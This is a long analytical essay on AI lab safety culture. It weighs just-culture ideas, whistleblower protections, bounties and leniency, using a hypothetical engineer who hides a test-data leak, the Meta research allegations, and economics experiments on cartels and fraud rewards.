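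Marx gives a similar example from a hospital. The rules said to label blood tubes at the patient's bedside, but a new member of staff labelled them at the nurses' station because the patient wanted the lights off. She then mistakenly labelled another tube of blood too, and the patient later had a bad reaction to a transfusion. Marx asks whether she would have told the truth if she had expected punishment for knowingly breaking the rule. She might have said she had followed the procedure and had no idea how the mix-up happened. An engineer in the same position could claim to have run the full comparison, and the lab would waste time looking for a fault in the software.

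In the third version, the engineer discovers the leak before launch, understands that the test result is now nearly worthless, and records the data as clean so that the model can ship on time. This is reckless, and the engineer deserves punishment even if the model turns out to be safe. Marx's equivalent is a blood-bank technologist who needed a second person to check a unit of blood. She disliked the supervisor, so she forged another colleague's initials rather than ask for the check. It was the right blood and nobody was hurt, but she had knowingly removed a safeguard.

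Reason would judge each act separately. If the engineer in the third version had also mistyped the file name, the engineer would still be blameless for that slip and would be punished only for hiding its result. Someone who has just made a mistake is then always better off admitting it than covering it up. Under Quinn's bounties, by contrast, confessing could end a person's career.

The second version exposes a weakness in the substitution test. If everyone on the team takes the same shortcut, a competent peer would have taken it too, so nobody is at fault under the test. Marx recognizes that standards can slide this way. Doctors on their rounds, he says, follow hand-washing rules only about half the time, which looks reckless to outsiders but normal to the staff. He thinks a hospital can declare a shortcut reckless, provided it acts against people who take it, even when no patient suffers.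 A lab could do the same with incomplete data checks, but its managers would have to enforce the rule even when that meant missing a launch date.

### Who draws the line

All of this assumes that someone can distinguish the three versions. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher then at Lund University's aviation school in Sweden, argues that no act is culpable in itself. People judge it culpable afterwards, and they could usually have described it differently. Reason's questions only lead to more questions. Staff often have to adapt written procedures to get the work done, so calling the adaptation a violation assumes that the rule was right and the worker wrong. Training that one person considers poor may be normal in the industry. Dekker therefore thinks that who draws the line between acceptable and culpable acts matters more than where they draw it.

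In the second version of the example, the manager who set the launch date might decide whether the engineer's shortcut was reasonable. That manager has an interest in finding that the engineer was careless and the deadline was fine. A similar problem arose when OpenAI itself judged the conduct of the three safety researchers it fired.

Dekker recommends that safety staff outside the chain of command handle incidents, and that colleagues who understand the work help judge them. Employees should know beforehand whom they must talk to and what could happen to them. He also considers outside judges, such as professional disciplinary boards, but a board might sacrifice one member to protect the profession's reputation. AI researchers have no licensing body, so for now the choice of judge is mostly between the company and the courts.

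Dekker's argument shows that fair procedure matters, but he accepts that people can make these judgements, and his argument doesn't make them all equally doubtful. Few colleagues would struggle to tell a forged record from a mistyped file name. His challenge is strongest for at-risk behaviour, where the same shortcut can look sensible to the team and reckless to an investigator.

Dekker has since argued for a restorative just culture. A conventional system, which he calls retributive, is used to determine what rule someone broke, how serious the breach was, and what the penalty should be. In *Restorative Just Culture Checklist*, Dekker (2024) asks instead who was hurt, what they need, and whose obligation it is to meet that need. Those hurt may include the person who made the mistake and their colleagues. He warns that companies can use the retributive version to get rid of people, and that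 people with more power in an organisation tend to find that version fairer.

In the case of the leaked questions, people who will use the model need a valid safety test, and the evaluation team needs to know which of its other results are unreliable. The engineer owes everyone a full account, and the manager may owe the team a later launch date. Firing the engineer would meet none of these needs. But the process relies on people telling the truth, which the engineer in the third version has already failed to do. It also works best when those affected can take part, which would be hard to arrange for the millions of strangers a dangerous model could harm.

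### Calls for a safety culture in AI

Several groups have urged AI developers to adopt such ideas. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends a "speak-up culture", partly because staff may come across new dangers by chance, and compares it to aviation's just culture. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to foster a healthy risk culture. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that includes letting staff challenge decisions. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says it also includes having internal reporting channels that people use and managers respond to.

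Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote a proposal by Shrishak for an AI near-miss database modelled on aviation. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and easy, and people who report would get limited immunity from fines. A trusted third party, not a regulator, would run the database. James Reason recommends much the same for any reporting scheme, and adds that the people who collect reports should have no power to punish and should quickly tell staff what their reports led to.

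Some of this already appears in company policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's framework 90% for speak-up culture but 50% for wider risk culture. Anthropic promised to let staff report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously, to protect them from retaliation, and to provide a route to the board for complaints about the officer in charge. These promises cover reports of noncompliance, and an engineer who has mistyped a file name may not think of the mistake as noncompliance.

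Written promises are also weak evidence of how people behave. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior* describes healthcare organisations that readily say they have a just culture but still have unjust disciplinary procedures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore calls for auditors to examine whether a lab actively looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident, as well as whether it has the right policies.

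In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that such a culture will take hold easily. They find the preconditions of disaster throughout the technology industry, including "no bad news" cultures, constant rush and weak internal controls. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the risk that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, but the organisation failed to act on what they knew. Kroll and colleagues, one of whom works at Google, want senior safety staff, honest self-examination after near misses, and rewards for "curmudgeons" who persistently find fault. They warn against safety rituals that nobody has shown to work.

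They also reject the concern with existential risk from hypothetical future AI, which worries many safety researchers at the labs. AI researchers don't agree on what a disaster would look like, as pilots and air traffic controllers broadly do, so they may also disagree about what counts as a near miss. Pilots also have a personal reason to take safety seriously because they are on the plane, whereas the worst harms from an AI model might come years later and fall mainly on people outside the lab. These differences don't make candour less useful to a lab, but they do make it harder to establish.

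### Sheltering the reckless

One objection is that fear makes people careful. Marx quotes a commentary on American criminal law, according to which the threat of punishment for carelessness gives people an extra motive to think before they act. He accepts that this is the right thing to weigh, but believes hospitals gain more from hearing about mistakes than from frightening the people who make them. The balance might be different in a lab where a single careless act could be catastrophic. Even there, someone who doesn't realise they are taking a risk is hard to deter.

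A more serious worry is that lenience protects the wrong people. A reckless engineer can claim to have made an honest mistake, and sympathetic colleagues may go along with it. The police officers who maintain Hanson's "blue wall of silence" presumably trust each other a great deal. Protecting reports can also protect the company. Dekker admits that rules that keep incident reports from prosecutors may also keep them from injured patients and their families.

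Defenders of just culture reply that it has never ruled out punishment. Reason says front-line staff usually know who the reckless "cowboys" are, and resent seeing them go unpunished. Colleagues are often most at risk from them, so a justified dismissal can make the workplace safer and seem fairer. A team that closes ranks and can't discuss awkward problems isn't psychologically safe by Edmondson's definition, however friendly its members are. Reason also describes aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers who constantly check each other's work without losing trust. They always worry about what might go wrong, but they don't take a colleague's question as an accusation.

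This is a good answer to the charge of lenience, but it is less convincing about colleagues who cover for one another. The manager and two colleagues who agree to release a model on the strength of a worthless test may feel entirely safe with each other and would say so in a survey. Edmondson's questions cover how people treat one another within the team, not whether they would report a problem to anyone outside it. Marx himself writes that nobody can expect people to report their own fraud in the interests of safety. In his blood-bank example, the forgery was discovered because the colleague whose initials had been forged noticed them and told the supervisor. If she had agreed to the forgery, both people who knew about it would have had a reason to keep quiet.

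## The case for combining them: blame-free error reports and rewards for exposing serious violations

A lab could treat honest mistakes, such as a mistyped file name, differently from serious violations, such as a forged record. It would not punish staff who admitted mistakes, and it would reward anyone who proved a serious violation. The reward would give colleagues who cover for one another a reason to stop, but it may also frighten people who have only made mistakes.

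Advocates of AI whistleblower law have developed part of this combined approach. In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) want companies to correct problems internally where they can, since that is quicker and avoids a public scandal, but they argue that employees need a way to go to the government if a company fails to respond. They want the law to protect anyone who reasonably believes something is dangerous, including people who turn out to be honestly mistaken. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, written by Bullock and Arnold (2025) for the think tank LawAI, makes a similar case and cites the Securities and Exchange Commission's reward programme as proof that insiders are valuable even in a heavily regulated industry.

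None of them proposes paying AI whistleblowers. Wilson and colleagues set seven requirements for a good law, covering matters such as retaliation, gagging contracts and trade secrets. A full combination would add a reward, borrowed from financial regulation, to these protections.

### When only one person knows

A simple model shows how a reward could affect someone who has made a mistake. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. An employee alone knows of an error. Reporting it brings a benefit *b*, the good the employee sees in having it fixed. But there is a chance *r* that someone will use the report against the employee, who then loses *L*. Silence is risky too. There is a chance *d* that the error will come out anyway, and an employee who has hidden it then loses *S*. On average, reporting is worth *b* − *rL* and silence is worth −*dS*, so the employee reports if

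*b* + *dS* > *rL*

Suppose *b* is 2, *S* is 100 and *L* is 50, so that being caught hiding an error is twice as bad as having a report used against you.

| Situation | *d* | *r* | *b* + *dS* | *rL* | The employee will |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.1 | 0.02 | 12 | 1 | Report |
| Bounties that colleagues can claim by using the report | 0.1 | 0.5 | 12 | 25 | Stay silent |
| Bounties that also make colleagues more likely to find the error | 0.3 | 0.5 | 32 | 25 | Report |
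| Bounties, with immunity for people who report themselves | 0.3 | 0.02 | 32 | 1 | Report |

The two rows without immunity differ only in *d*, the chance that the error comes out anyway. When *r* is 0.5, *d* has to exceed 0.23 before reporting becomes the better choice. Suspicious colleagues can raise *d* only if they can see evidence of the error. If a dozen engineers work with the same training data, a bounty gives them all a reason to check it, and whoever made the mistake is better off reporting it first. But if the leaked test questions are in a file that nobody else opens, the bounty raises only *r* and leaves *d* at 0.1, so suspicion makes it safer to say nothing.

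Heavier penalties don't solve this. If a bounty scheme's fines made both *S* and *L* ten times larger, the employee with the unopened file would compare 102 with 250 and still stay silent. To change that decision, the scheme would have to punish hiding an error much more than admitting it, which means being lenient to people who come forward.

Trust alone can be enough for employees to report, but bounties with immunity matter when fixing the error would hurt the person who reports it. Suppose a delayed launch would cost the employee a bonus, so that *b* is −15. Under trust, the left side falls to −5 and the employee keeps quiet. With bounties and immunity, it is 15 and the employee reports. Again, if colleagues can't see the problem, *d* stays at 0.1 and the bounty makes no difference.

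In practice, employees act on their own guesses about *d* and *r*, which may be far from the true values.

### How lenient to be

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) sets out an economic model of this choice for offenders who can turn themselves in. An offender who confesses is sure to pay a penalty, while one who keeps quiet risks a larger one. Offenders confess only if the penalty for confessing is no more than the larger penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. This is the same comparison as between *rL* and *dS*, without the benefit *b*.

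For example, if the fine is $100,000 and one offender in ten gets caught, the penalty for confessing can't be more than $10,000. Kaplow and Shavell would set it at exactly that amount. That doesn't make offending more attractive, because an offender expects to lose $10,000 either way, and it saves the authorities the cost of investigating everyone who confesses.

The weaker the evidence against someone, the larger the reduction in punishment for confessing has to be. If half of all offenders get caught, a 50% reduction is enough, but if only one in a hundred does, it has to be 99%. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that suspects should get a large reduction if they confess before the police have much evidence and a small one if they wait until the police have plenty.

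The same reasoning supports treating errors and violations differently in a lab. If only one employee knows about an error, the chance of discovery is close to zero, so the penalty for admitting it must also be close to zero for the employee to report it. The lab loses little by granting immunity, because the threat of punishment hardly worries someone who is almost certain to get away with it. When ten people know about a violation, exposure is more likely, and a smaller reduction in the penalty may be enough to make one of them confess.

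Kaplow and Shavell think employers could use the same approach with staff who admit to drug use or petty theft, and would then need to do less policing. A confession saves further effort when everyone knows that something has gone wrong but not who did it, because it ends the investigation. In a lab that has discovered leaked test questions, a confession would also clear the rest of the team.

The theory fits violations better than errors, because the offenders it describes choose to do harm for their own benefit and usually know that they have done it. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that some don't know, such as a company that uses a chemical without realising it is regulated. Similarly, an engineer who checked only a sample of the training data may not realise that this breaks a safety rule, in which case an amnesty for rule-breakers would not prompt the engineer to report it.

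In their model, if every guilty person confesses but investigators sometimes make mistakes, everyone they punish after an investigation is innocent. No lab will get every guilty person to confess, but as more people accept immunity, a larger share of the remaining accusations will be false, so whoever pays the rewards would have to become more sceptical of them.

### When it is safer not to look

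The discussion so far assumes that the employee has already found the error, though people who fear what they might find can avoid looking. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) studies this problem in companies that pollute. A company must investigate before it can fix a problem, but investigating produces documents and informed employees, which make it easier for the regulator to discover the problem too.

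In Colorado, the brewer Coors conducted a costly review of its operations and found that beer spilled during brewing was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. After Coors disclosed this, the state sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the emissions without the company's review.

Pfaff and Sanchirico give an example in which the regulator detects a problem 30% of the time if the company has investigated and 15% of the time if it hasn't. To make companies that have investigated pay, on average, for the harm they cause, the regulator must set the fine at three and a third times the harm. A company that hasn't investigated faces the same fine but is half as likely to pay it, so on average it pays for half the harm. Companies will therefore investigate too little.

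Their solution is to fine companies less if they have investigated. A regulator usually can't tell how hard a company has looked, but it knows how it found the problem. Suppose that internal documents help expose 70% of the violations the regulator catches at companies that have investigated, and 20% at companies that haven't. The regulator could then fine a company four-thirds of the harm when documents helped, and eight times the harm when they didn't. (The article prints the lower figure as one-third, but its percentages require four-thirds.) A company then expects to pay for exactly the harm it causes whether or not it investigates, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant.

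For AI, this would mean a smaller fine for a lab whose own evaluation revealed a danger than for a lab that never tested for it. That goes against the usual view that people who knew about a danger deserve more punishment. It would also be hard to defend if the lab had read the evaluation and released the model anyway. Another proposal from Pfaff and Sanchirico avoids some of this difficulty by adding an extra fine for any harm that the company would have fixed if it had looked. A lab that skipped a one-day comparison of its training data with its test questions would then pay more, while a lab that did the comparison and fixed the leak would pay nothing.

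An individual engineer has a similar choice. Running the full comparison leaves a record of whatever it finds. If colleagues can earn money from that record, the engineer may prefer to check a small sample and hope nothing is wrong.

### The allegations against Meta

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, may have reacted to leaks in this way. In 2021 the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents, and the press reported that the company's own research had found Instagram harmful to teenage girls. *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) reports that in September 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, asked his senior managers whether Meta should stop studying how its products harm users' mental health. In an email quoted by 9to5Mac, he wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff". According to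 a summary of the emails by Particle.news, *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta’s Social-Issue Research*, the managers discussed disbanding or outsourcing some research teams but preferred to centralise sensitive work.

In 2025 six current and former employees told Congress that Meta had gone on to suppress research into harm to children. One of them was Jason Sattizahn, a researcher there for six years. In his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he alleged that after Haugen's disclosures the company's lawyers reviewed and edited nearly every report he published. He says they blocked some studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the information, changed others so that they would collect less incriminating data, and restricted who inside the company could see the results.

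Meta denies this. According to Sattizahn, the company disputed that lawyers could approve or reject research and said lawyers never edited results. A spokesperson said Meta had no blanket ban on research about children under 13 and that the allegations fit a "predetermined and false narrative". Another said the company had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Meta also said privacy law required it to delete information collected from younger children without a parent's verified consent. Sattizahn replies that the six never alleged a blanket ban, that they did many of those studies themselves, and that in the disputed case the child's mother had consented.

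Two more of the six, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, gave up their anonymity in July 2026 after losing their jobs. In a letter that Senator Grassley (2026) forwarded to Meta, their lawyers allege that managers told DeFriez and Sevedge to avoid research that could make the company liable under children's privacy law, and that Meta fired them for talking to Congress. DeFriez says Meta told him that it had cut his role in a reorganisation.

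The emails are the best evidence that leaks made Meta's leaders consider doing less research, because Zuckerberg wrote them at the time and had no reason to exaggerate. But they show only what he considered, and the claim that lawyers then censored research rests mainly on accounts from people in dispute with the company. The number of studies doesn't settle whether research was censored, because a company can approve 180 studies and still block the few that might reveal serious harm.

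If Meta did hope to limit its liability by knowing less, the plan failed. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury awarded the state $375 million after finding that the company had misled consumers about safety and endangered children. In August Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified in another trial that Instagram's attitude to users under 13 was "don't ask, don't tell" (Ortutay, *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*, 2026). Meta rejected the states' claims, but a week later it agreed to pay $17 billion to settle with 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

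An AI lab could respond to these events by doing more safety research or by writing less of it down. Bounties would make leaks more likely and so tempt labs more to avoid damning results. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff in 2025 that people leak to force the company to change, but "the opposite is more likely". A lab whose leaders thought like this might drop an evaluation it expected its model to fail, leaving staff with no result to report for a reward. A bounty on dangerous development therefore needs a rule requiring labs to test for the danger.

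### Keeping rewards away from honest mistakes

To combine the two approaches, a lab or legislature would have to prevent the reward from raising *r*, the chance that someone will use an honest report against the person who made it.

Immunity for people who report themselves is the most important safeguard, but it needs limits. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe a US Environmental Protection Agency policy from December 1995 that waived the punitive part of a fine for companies that discovered a violation through regular audits. The companies had to disclose the violation within 10 days, correct it within 60, prevent it from happening again and cooperate with the agency. Violations that were repeated or caused serious harm didn't qualify.

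Some evidence supports limited immunity. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across American states from 1989 to 2003. Pollution tended to fall where states gave limited immunity to companies that reported themselves, or let companies keep their audits confidential. Pollution rose where states gave more sweeping immunity, which Guerrero and Innes attribute to companies having less reason to prevent it. The study covered companies rather than individual engineers, but staff might likewise become careless at a lab that forgave everything.

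The deadlines and the duty to help fix the problem would suit a lab well, but the exclusion of serious harm would not, because a lab most needs to hear about errors that nearly caused a disaster. A better rule would exclude people who knowingly took a serious risk, whatever the outcome, as David Marx's version of just culture does.

Immunity must also cover both the lab and the employee who reports. Angelucci and Han point out that most schemes reduce penalties for companies that report themselves, and often protect their employees too. Schemes in which employees report on their own are rare, and have no systematic way of deciding what happens to the company. Managers would have reason to discourage engineers from confessing to a regulator if the lab still faced the full fine, and engineers would keep quiet if the lab had immunity but could still fire them.

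Error reports should go to a body that has no role in paying rewards and, as Reason recommends, no power to punish. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* recommends a government office or hotline for reports about AI risks, partly because it could handle trade secrets securely. That office would be a natural place to claim a reward, so reports of honest mistakes should go elsewhere, such as to the lab's safety team or a trusted outside organisation.

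Either body could connect reports from people who don't know about each other. Wilson and colleagues describe whistleblowers at the aircraft maker Boeing who had each seen safety hazards but didn't know about one another, which made it easier for the company to dismiss them one at a time. Splitting reports between two bodies makes them harder to connect. The bodies could share technical details without names, although in a small team those details may be enough to identify someone.

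Confidentiality should cover the report itself but not the facts it describes. Otherwise a manager who had rigged a test could report it as an "error" and prevent anyone from using those facts. Investigators should remain free to prove the rigging with other evidence, such as messages or colleagues' testimony.

The standard for a reward should be higher than the standard for protection. The draft of California's whistleblower bill that LawAI examined protected employees only if they reported certain risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people or causing at least $1 billion in damage, or if they reported false statements about how the company managed such risks. LawAI thinks this is too strict. An employee whose lab hid that its model gave excellent help with conventional explosives might get no protection. But a strict standard is reasonable for a large payment. People who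 are worried and might be wrong should be protected, because a lab needs to hear from them, but only someone who can prove that others knowingly broke an important safety rule should get money.

Nobody should earn a reward from a colleague's own error report. This is hard to enforce, because someone who reads the report can find other evidence of the same error. Colleagues might also race to report first. Suppose an engineer finds the leaked questions on Monday, a colleague overhears the engineer discussing them and files a claim on Tuesday, and the engineer reports the leak on Wednesday. If only the first report counts, the engineer loses and will avoid discussing suspicions with anyone next time. A grace period like the Environmental Protection Agency's 10 days would protect the engineer and leave the colleague with nothing to gain by rushing.

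Hanson's problem of the bounty hunter who waits for a crime would also return, because an employee would earn nothing for reporting an error but perhaps a large sum if managers later covered it up. The scheme could refuse payment to anyone who knew about the original error and didn't report it promptly, unless they had good reason to think that reporting it was dangerous or pointless. People could abuse that exception, but without it the rule would deny payment to employees whose managers were corrupt from the start.

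### Error or violation?

All these rules assume that people can tell which kind of problem they have, but often nobody can at the time. Bullock and Arnold imagine a lab whose routine safety test shows that users could trick its new model into carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to get round, releases the model and misrepresents the test results in public. Even here, Bullock and Arnold say, it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. They compare this to Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. Courts disagreed about whether similar services were legal until the Supreme Court ruled in 2005.

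Most cases in a lab would be less clear than that. Suppose the engineer reports the leaked questions and the manager replies that they make up only 3% of the test, so the result still stands. The manager may be right, may have made an honest misjudgement, or may be inventing an excuse to protect the launch date. The engineer can't tell which, because that depends on what the manager believed. If the engineer uses the error channel, a cover-up might continue, but claiming a reward might mean accusing an honest person.

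People who report a problem shouldn't have to decide whether it was an error or a violation. The scheme could protect them whichever channel they choose, and still let them claim a reward if something they reported as an error turns out to be a violation. The independent safety staff whom Dekker recommends could classify the case later, when there is more evidence.

This helps people who report others more than those who report themselves. The engineer who checked only a sample of the data needs to know beforehand whether immunity will apply. With the numbers used earlier, an employee whose error has a 10% chance of being discovered will report it only if the risk of the report backfiring is below 24%. If the chance of discovery is 30%, the employee will accept a risk of up to 64%. So the scheme could still work if some decisions about who deserves immunity are wrong, especially where colleagues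 can see the problem.

People would also dispute whether an act was an error or a violation. Those claiming a reward would try to show that it was a violation, since they get paid only for violations, while those accused would say they had made a mistake. The scheme therefore needs to presume one or the other in doubtful cases, and the better presumption depends on how many people knew about the act.

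If only one person knew about a problem and reported it promptly, the lab should presume an honest error. Some reckless people would escape punishment, but without the promise of immunity the lab would probably never have heard from them. If several people knew, the lab had a better chance of finding out anyway, so it would give up more by forgiving all of them. It could then grant immunity only to the first person to come forward and treat the rest under the ordinary rules of just culture. In either case, anyone claiming a reward should have to prove that the accused knew what they were doing.

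Neither immunity nor a reward does much to encourage people to report alignment concerns, which usually involve no mistake to confess and no offender to expose. Legal protection may not help either, because Bullock and Arnold expect that the main federal bill would probably not cover fears of highly speculative future harm. An employee with such a fear depends on managers and colleagues who will listen before there is proof.

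## Do rewards for informing bring out more information or less?

Economists have closely tested whether rewards make people inform on cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep their prices high. Every member knows about the violation, and it lasts only while they all keep quiet. Most rich countries now offer leniency to the first member who confesses, and South Korea and the UK have also introduced rewards for informers. Convictions rose sharply under leniency, but that doesn't show whether leniency prevents cartels, because nobody knows how many go undiscovered. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because researchers can count every cartel that forms.

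### Cartels in the laboratory

In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) asked 390 students in Stockholm and Rome to run imaginary companies. The students worked at computers in anonymous pairs, and each chose a price from 0 to 12 in every round. If both charged 3, the ordinary competitive price, each earned 100 points. If both charged 9, each earned 180. But a player who agreed on 9 and then charged 7 earned 296 and left the partner with 20. Every 200 points were worth one euro.

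A pair formed a cartel if both players chose to discuss prices before setting them. Each then set a price and could secretly report the cartel before seeing what the other had done. Once the prices appeared, both had another chance to report. If neither player reported, the imaginary authority had a 10% chance of discovering the cartel, in which case it fined each player 200 points. After every round, a pair had an 85% chance of staying together.

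Different groups of students played under different rules. With no enforcement, cartels were legal. Under plain fines, if either member reported, both were fined, including the one who reported. Under leniency, a player who reported alone paid nothing and the partner paid the full fine. If both reported, each paid half the fine. Under rewards, a player who reported alone also received the partner's fine.

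| | No enforcement | Plain fines | Leniency | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the time that pairs had a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Chance that a player outside a cartel tried to form one | 84% | 57% | 38% | 48% |
| Chance per round that a member reported the cartel | – | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Average price | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

Cartels were less than half as common under leniency as under plain fines. About 70% of the players who undercut a partner under leniency also secretly reported the cartel, so players had good reason to distrust each other. With rewards, players reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the first round, and only one pair kept its cartel going for the rest of the match.

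Betrayal also had a lasting effect. After a secret report, players almost never tried to collude again. Under plain fines, they restarted close to 40% of convicted cartels straight away. The authority itself discovered cartels more often under plain fines than under leniency, and such a discovery gave the partners no reason to distrust each other.

However, players tried to form cartels more often under rewards than under leniency, apparently to lure a partner into one and collect the fine. These players helped to start the crime, whereas Hanson worries about bounty hunters who wait for one to happen. Under leniency, the cartels that survived charged an average of 7.0, compared with 5.0 when cartels were legal, and their members cheated each other less often, so average prices hardly fell. A lab might likewise end up with fewer conspiracies but more determined ones.

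The ability to inform can even hold a conspiracy together. When informers were fined like everyone else, players whose partners had cheated them still reported the cartel 29% of the time, although they lost 200 points by doing so. In extra sessions in Rome, removing the option to report lowered the average cartel price from 5.0 to 3.6. Players had apparently kept their agreements partly because they feared revenge. People who can incriminate each other may therefore stay loyal unless the law spares informers from punishment.

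The effect of leniency also varied between cities. In the first round with a new partner, 71% of students in Rome tried to form a cartel under plain fines and 22% did under leniency. In Stockholm the figures were 66% and 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the results differed between cities, neither group is a safe guide to how the staff of an AI lab would react.

### How much trust a secret needs

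The players in this experiment could fear both the authority and each other. *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, by Le Coq, Spagnolo and colleagues, separated the two fears in a similar experiment with 256 students in Rome. In some sessions the authority had no chance of discovering a cartel by itself, so players could be fined only if one of them reported it. The fine was 1,000 points, or five euros.

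Their theory is that each set of rules requires a minimum level of trust. Suppose a player thinks that the partner will be loyal with probability *t*. If the partner is loyal, staying loyal too earns the player *B* more than betrayal would. If the partner turns out to be a traitor, loyalty costs the player *A* compared with having betrayed the partner as well. Loyalty pays only if *tB* is at least (1 − *t*)*A*, which means that

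*t* ≥ *A* / (*A* + *B*)

In the cartel game, each round has an 85% chance of leading to another, so a match lasts about 6.7 rounds on average and two loyal players can expect 1,200 points each. Suppose that after any betrayal both players charge the competitive price for the rest of the match. Someone who betrays a loyal partner then earns 296 points once and 100 a round afterwards, for an expected total of 863, so *B* is 1,200 − 863 = 337. If the partner is a traitor, a loyal player earns 20 in that round and a fellow traitor earns 171, so *A* is 151. Staying loyal is therefore the better choice only if the player is at least 31% sure that the partner will too.

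Leniency leaves *B* unchanged but raises *A*, because the loyal player now pays the whole fine while a fellow traitor who also reports pays half. Rewards also lower *B*, because they make it more profitable to betray someone loyal. Leaving aside any risk from the authority, the minimum level of trust is:

| | Fine of 200 points | Fine of 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fines | 31% | 31% |
| Leniency | 43% | 66% |
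| Reward equal to the partner's fine | 65% | No level of trust is enough |

The students behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts. When the fine was 1,000 points, leniency was available and the authority could not discover cartels on its own, students tried to form cartels nearly 50 percentage points less often than with no enforcement. Every player who undercut a partner in those sessions also reported the cartel. Giving the authority a 2% chance of discovering cartels made no significant difference.

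Distrust explains only part of the drop. Plain fines should have deterred nobody in these sessions, since players could be fined only if one of them reported, and that player would have to pay a fine too. Yet attempts fell roughly half as much under plain fines as under leniency. Some players may have been put off just by learning that cartels were forbidden, because the instructions for players with no enforcement didn't mention fines or illegality. Attempts were about 26 points lower under leniency than under plain fines, a difference Le Coq and colleagues attribute mainly to fear of betrayal.

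This is good evidence for Quinn's claim that people who suspect each other find it harder to break the law together, even without police. But the students had no useful work to do together that distrust could disrupt, and they couldn't make a false report or break a rule by accident. An engineer who wants to tell a colleague about leaked test questions has to weigh similar risks to a player thinking of joining a cartel. If the colleague could use the conversation to claim a bounty, *A* is larger and the engineer needs more trust before speaking, so the rules that deter price-fixing could also deter this conversation.

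### Paying people to expose fraud

Outside laboratory experiments, some of the best evidence comes from research on fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied every reported case in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that people were significantly more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to information or could earn a reward. In an earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) calculated that employees revealed 19% of the frauds, auditors 14% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 6%. Rewards helped uncover frauds against the government without leading to more frivolous lawsuits. The research covers only frauds that came out, and those that stayed secret may have been different.

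The rewards in those government cases came from the False Claims Act, an American law that lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) examined more than 5,000 of these lawsuits, filed from 1994 to 2012. During that period, three appeals-court decisions made informing more profitable in some parts of the country but not in others. They compared how the number and quality of lawsuits changed in the affected and unaffected regions.

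Courts where the potential rewards had grown received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average claim, and joined and settled a slightly larger share of claims. If the extra money had mainly attracted people with weak claims, the department would probably have dismissed more claims quickly. These results are more convincing than a list of big payouts, because companies and whistleblowers did not choose which courts would raise the rewards.

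The study also tested the main objection to bounties, that employees will go straight to the authorities without telling their employers. The share of whistleblowers who had first reported internally did not fall, but the study counted only people who eventually sued. Suppose that 1,000 employees raise concerns only inside their companies, while another 100 sue, half of them after an internal report. A larger reward brings the number of lawsuits to 107, still with about half reported internally first. The court records would look the same whether the 1,000 had stayed at 1,000 or fallen to 700. The study therefore can't show whether rewards discourage the ordinary internal reports that a lab depends on.

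An earlier version, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), found that only 50% of the whistleblowers had gone to their employer first. They were less likely to do so in badly governed companies, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. This suggests that many whistleblowers skip internal channels because they expect the company to ignore the report or retaliate.

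If so, their fears were often justified. In their lawsuits, employees said companies ignored most of their complaints and opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases. More than a third said they had lost their jobs, and about 16% reported harassment. Only 21% of cases involved no retaliation. These are one side's claims in a legal dispute, and employees whose companies listened to them had less reason to sue.

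Dey and colleagues used public records to estimate what informing cost people. They compared up to 1,168 whistleblowers with coworkers of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs. The whistleblowers' long-term income was about 8.6%, or $6,500 a year, lower than their coworkers'. The average reward they could expect was about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for more than 20 years. Staff at a frontier lab can have much more to lose. For someone earning $1 million a year, an 8.6% loss is $86,000 a year, which the same reward would cover for less than two years.

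Reward laws like these may also help to deter fraud, according to research by Heemin Lee described by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Lee studied companies subject to state versions of the False Claims Act and companies covered by the SEC's reward programme.

### The SEC's reward programme

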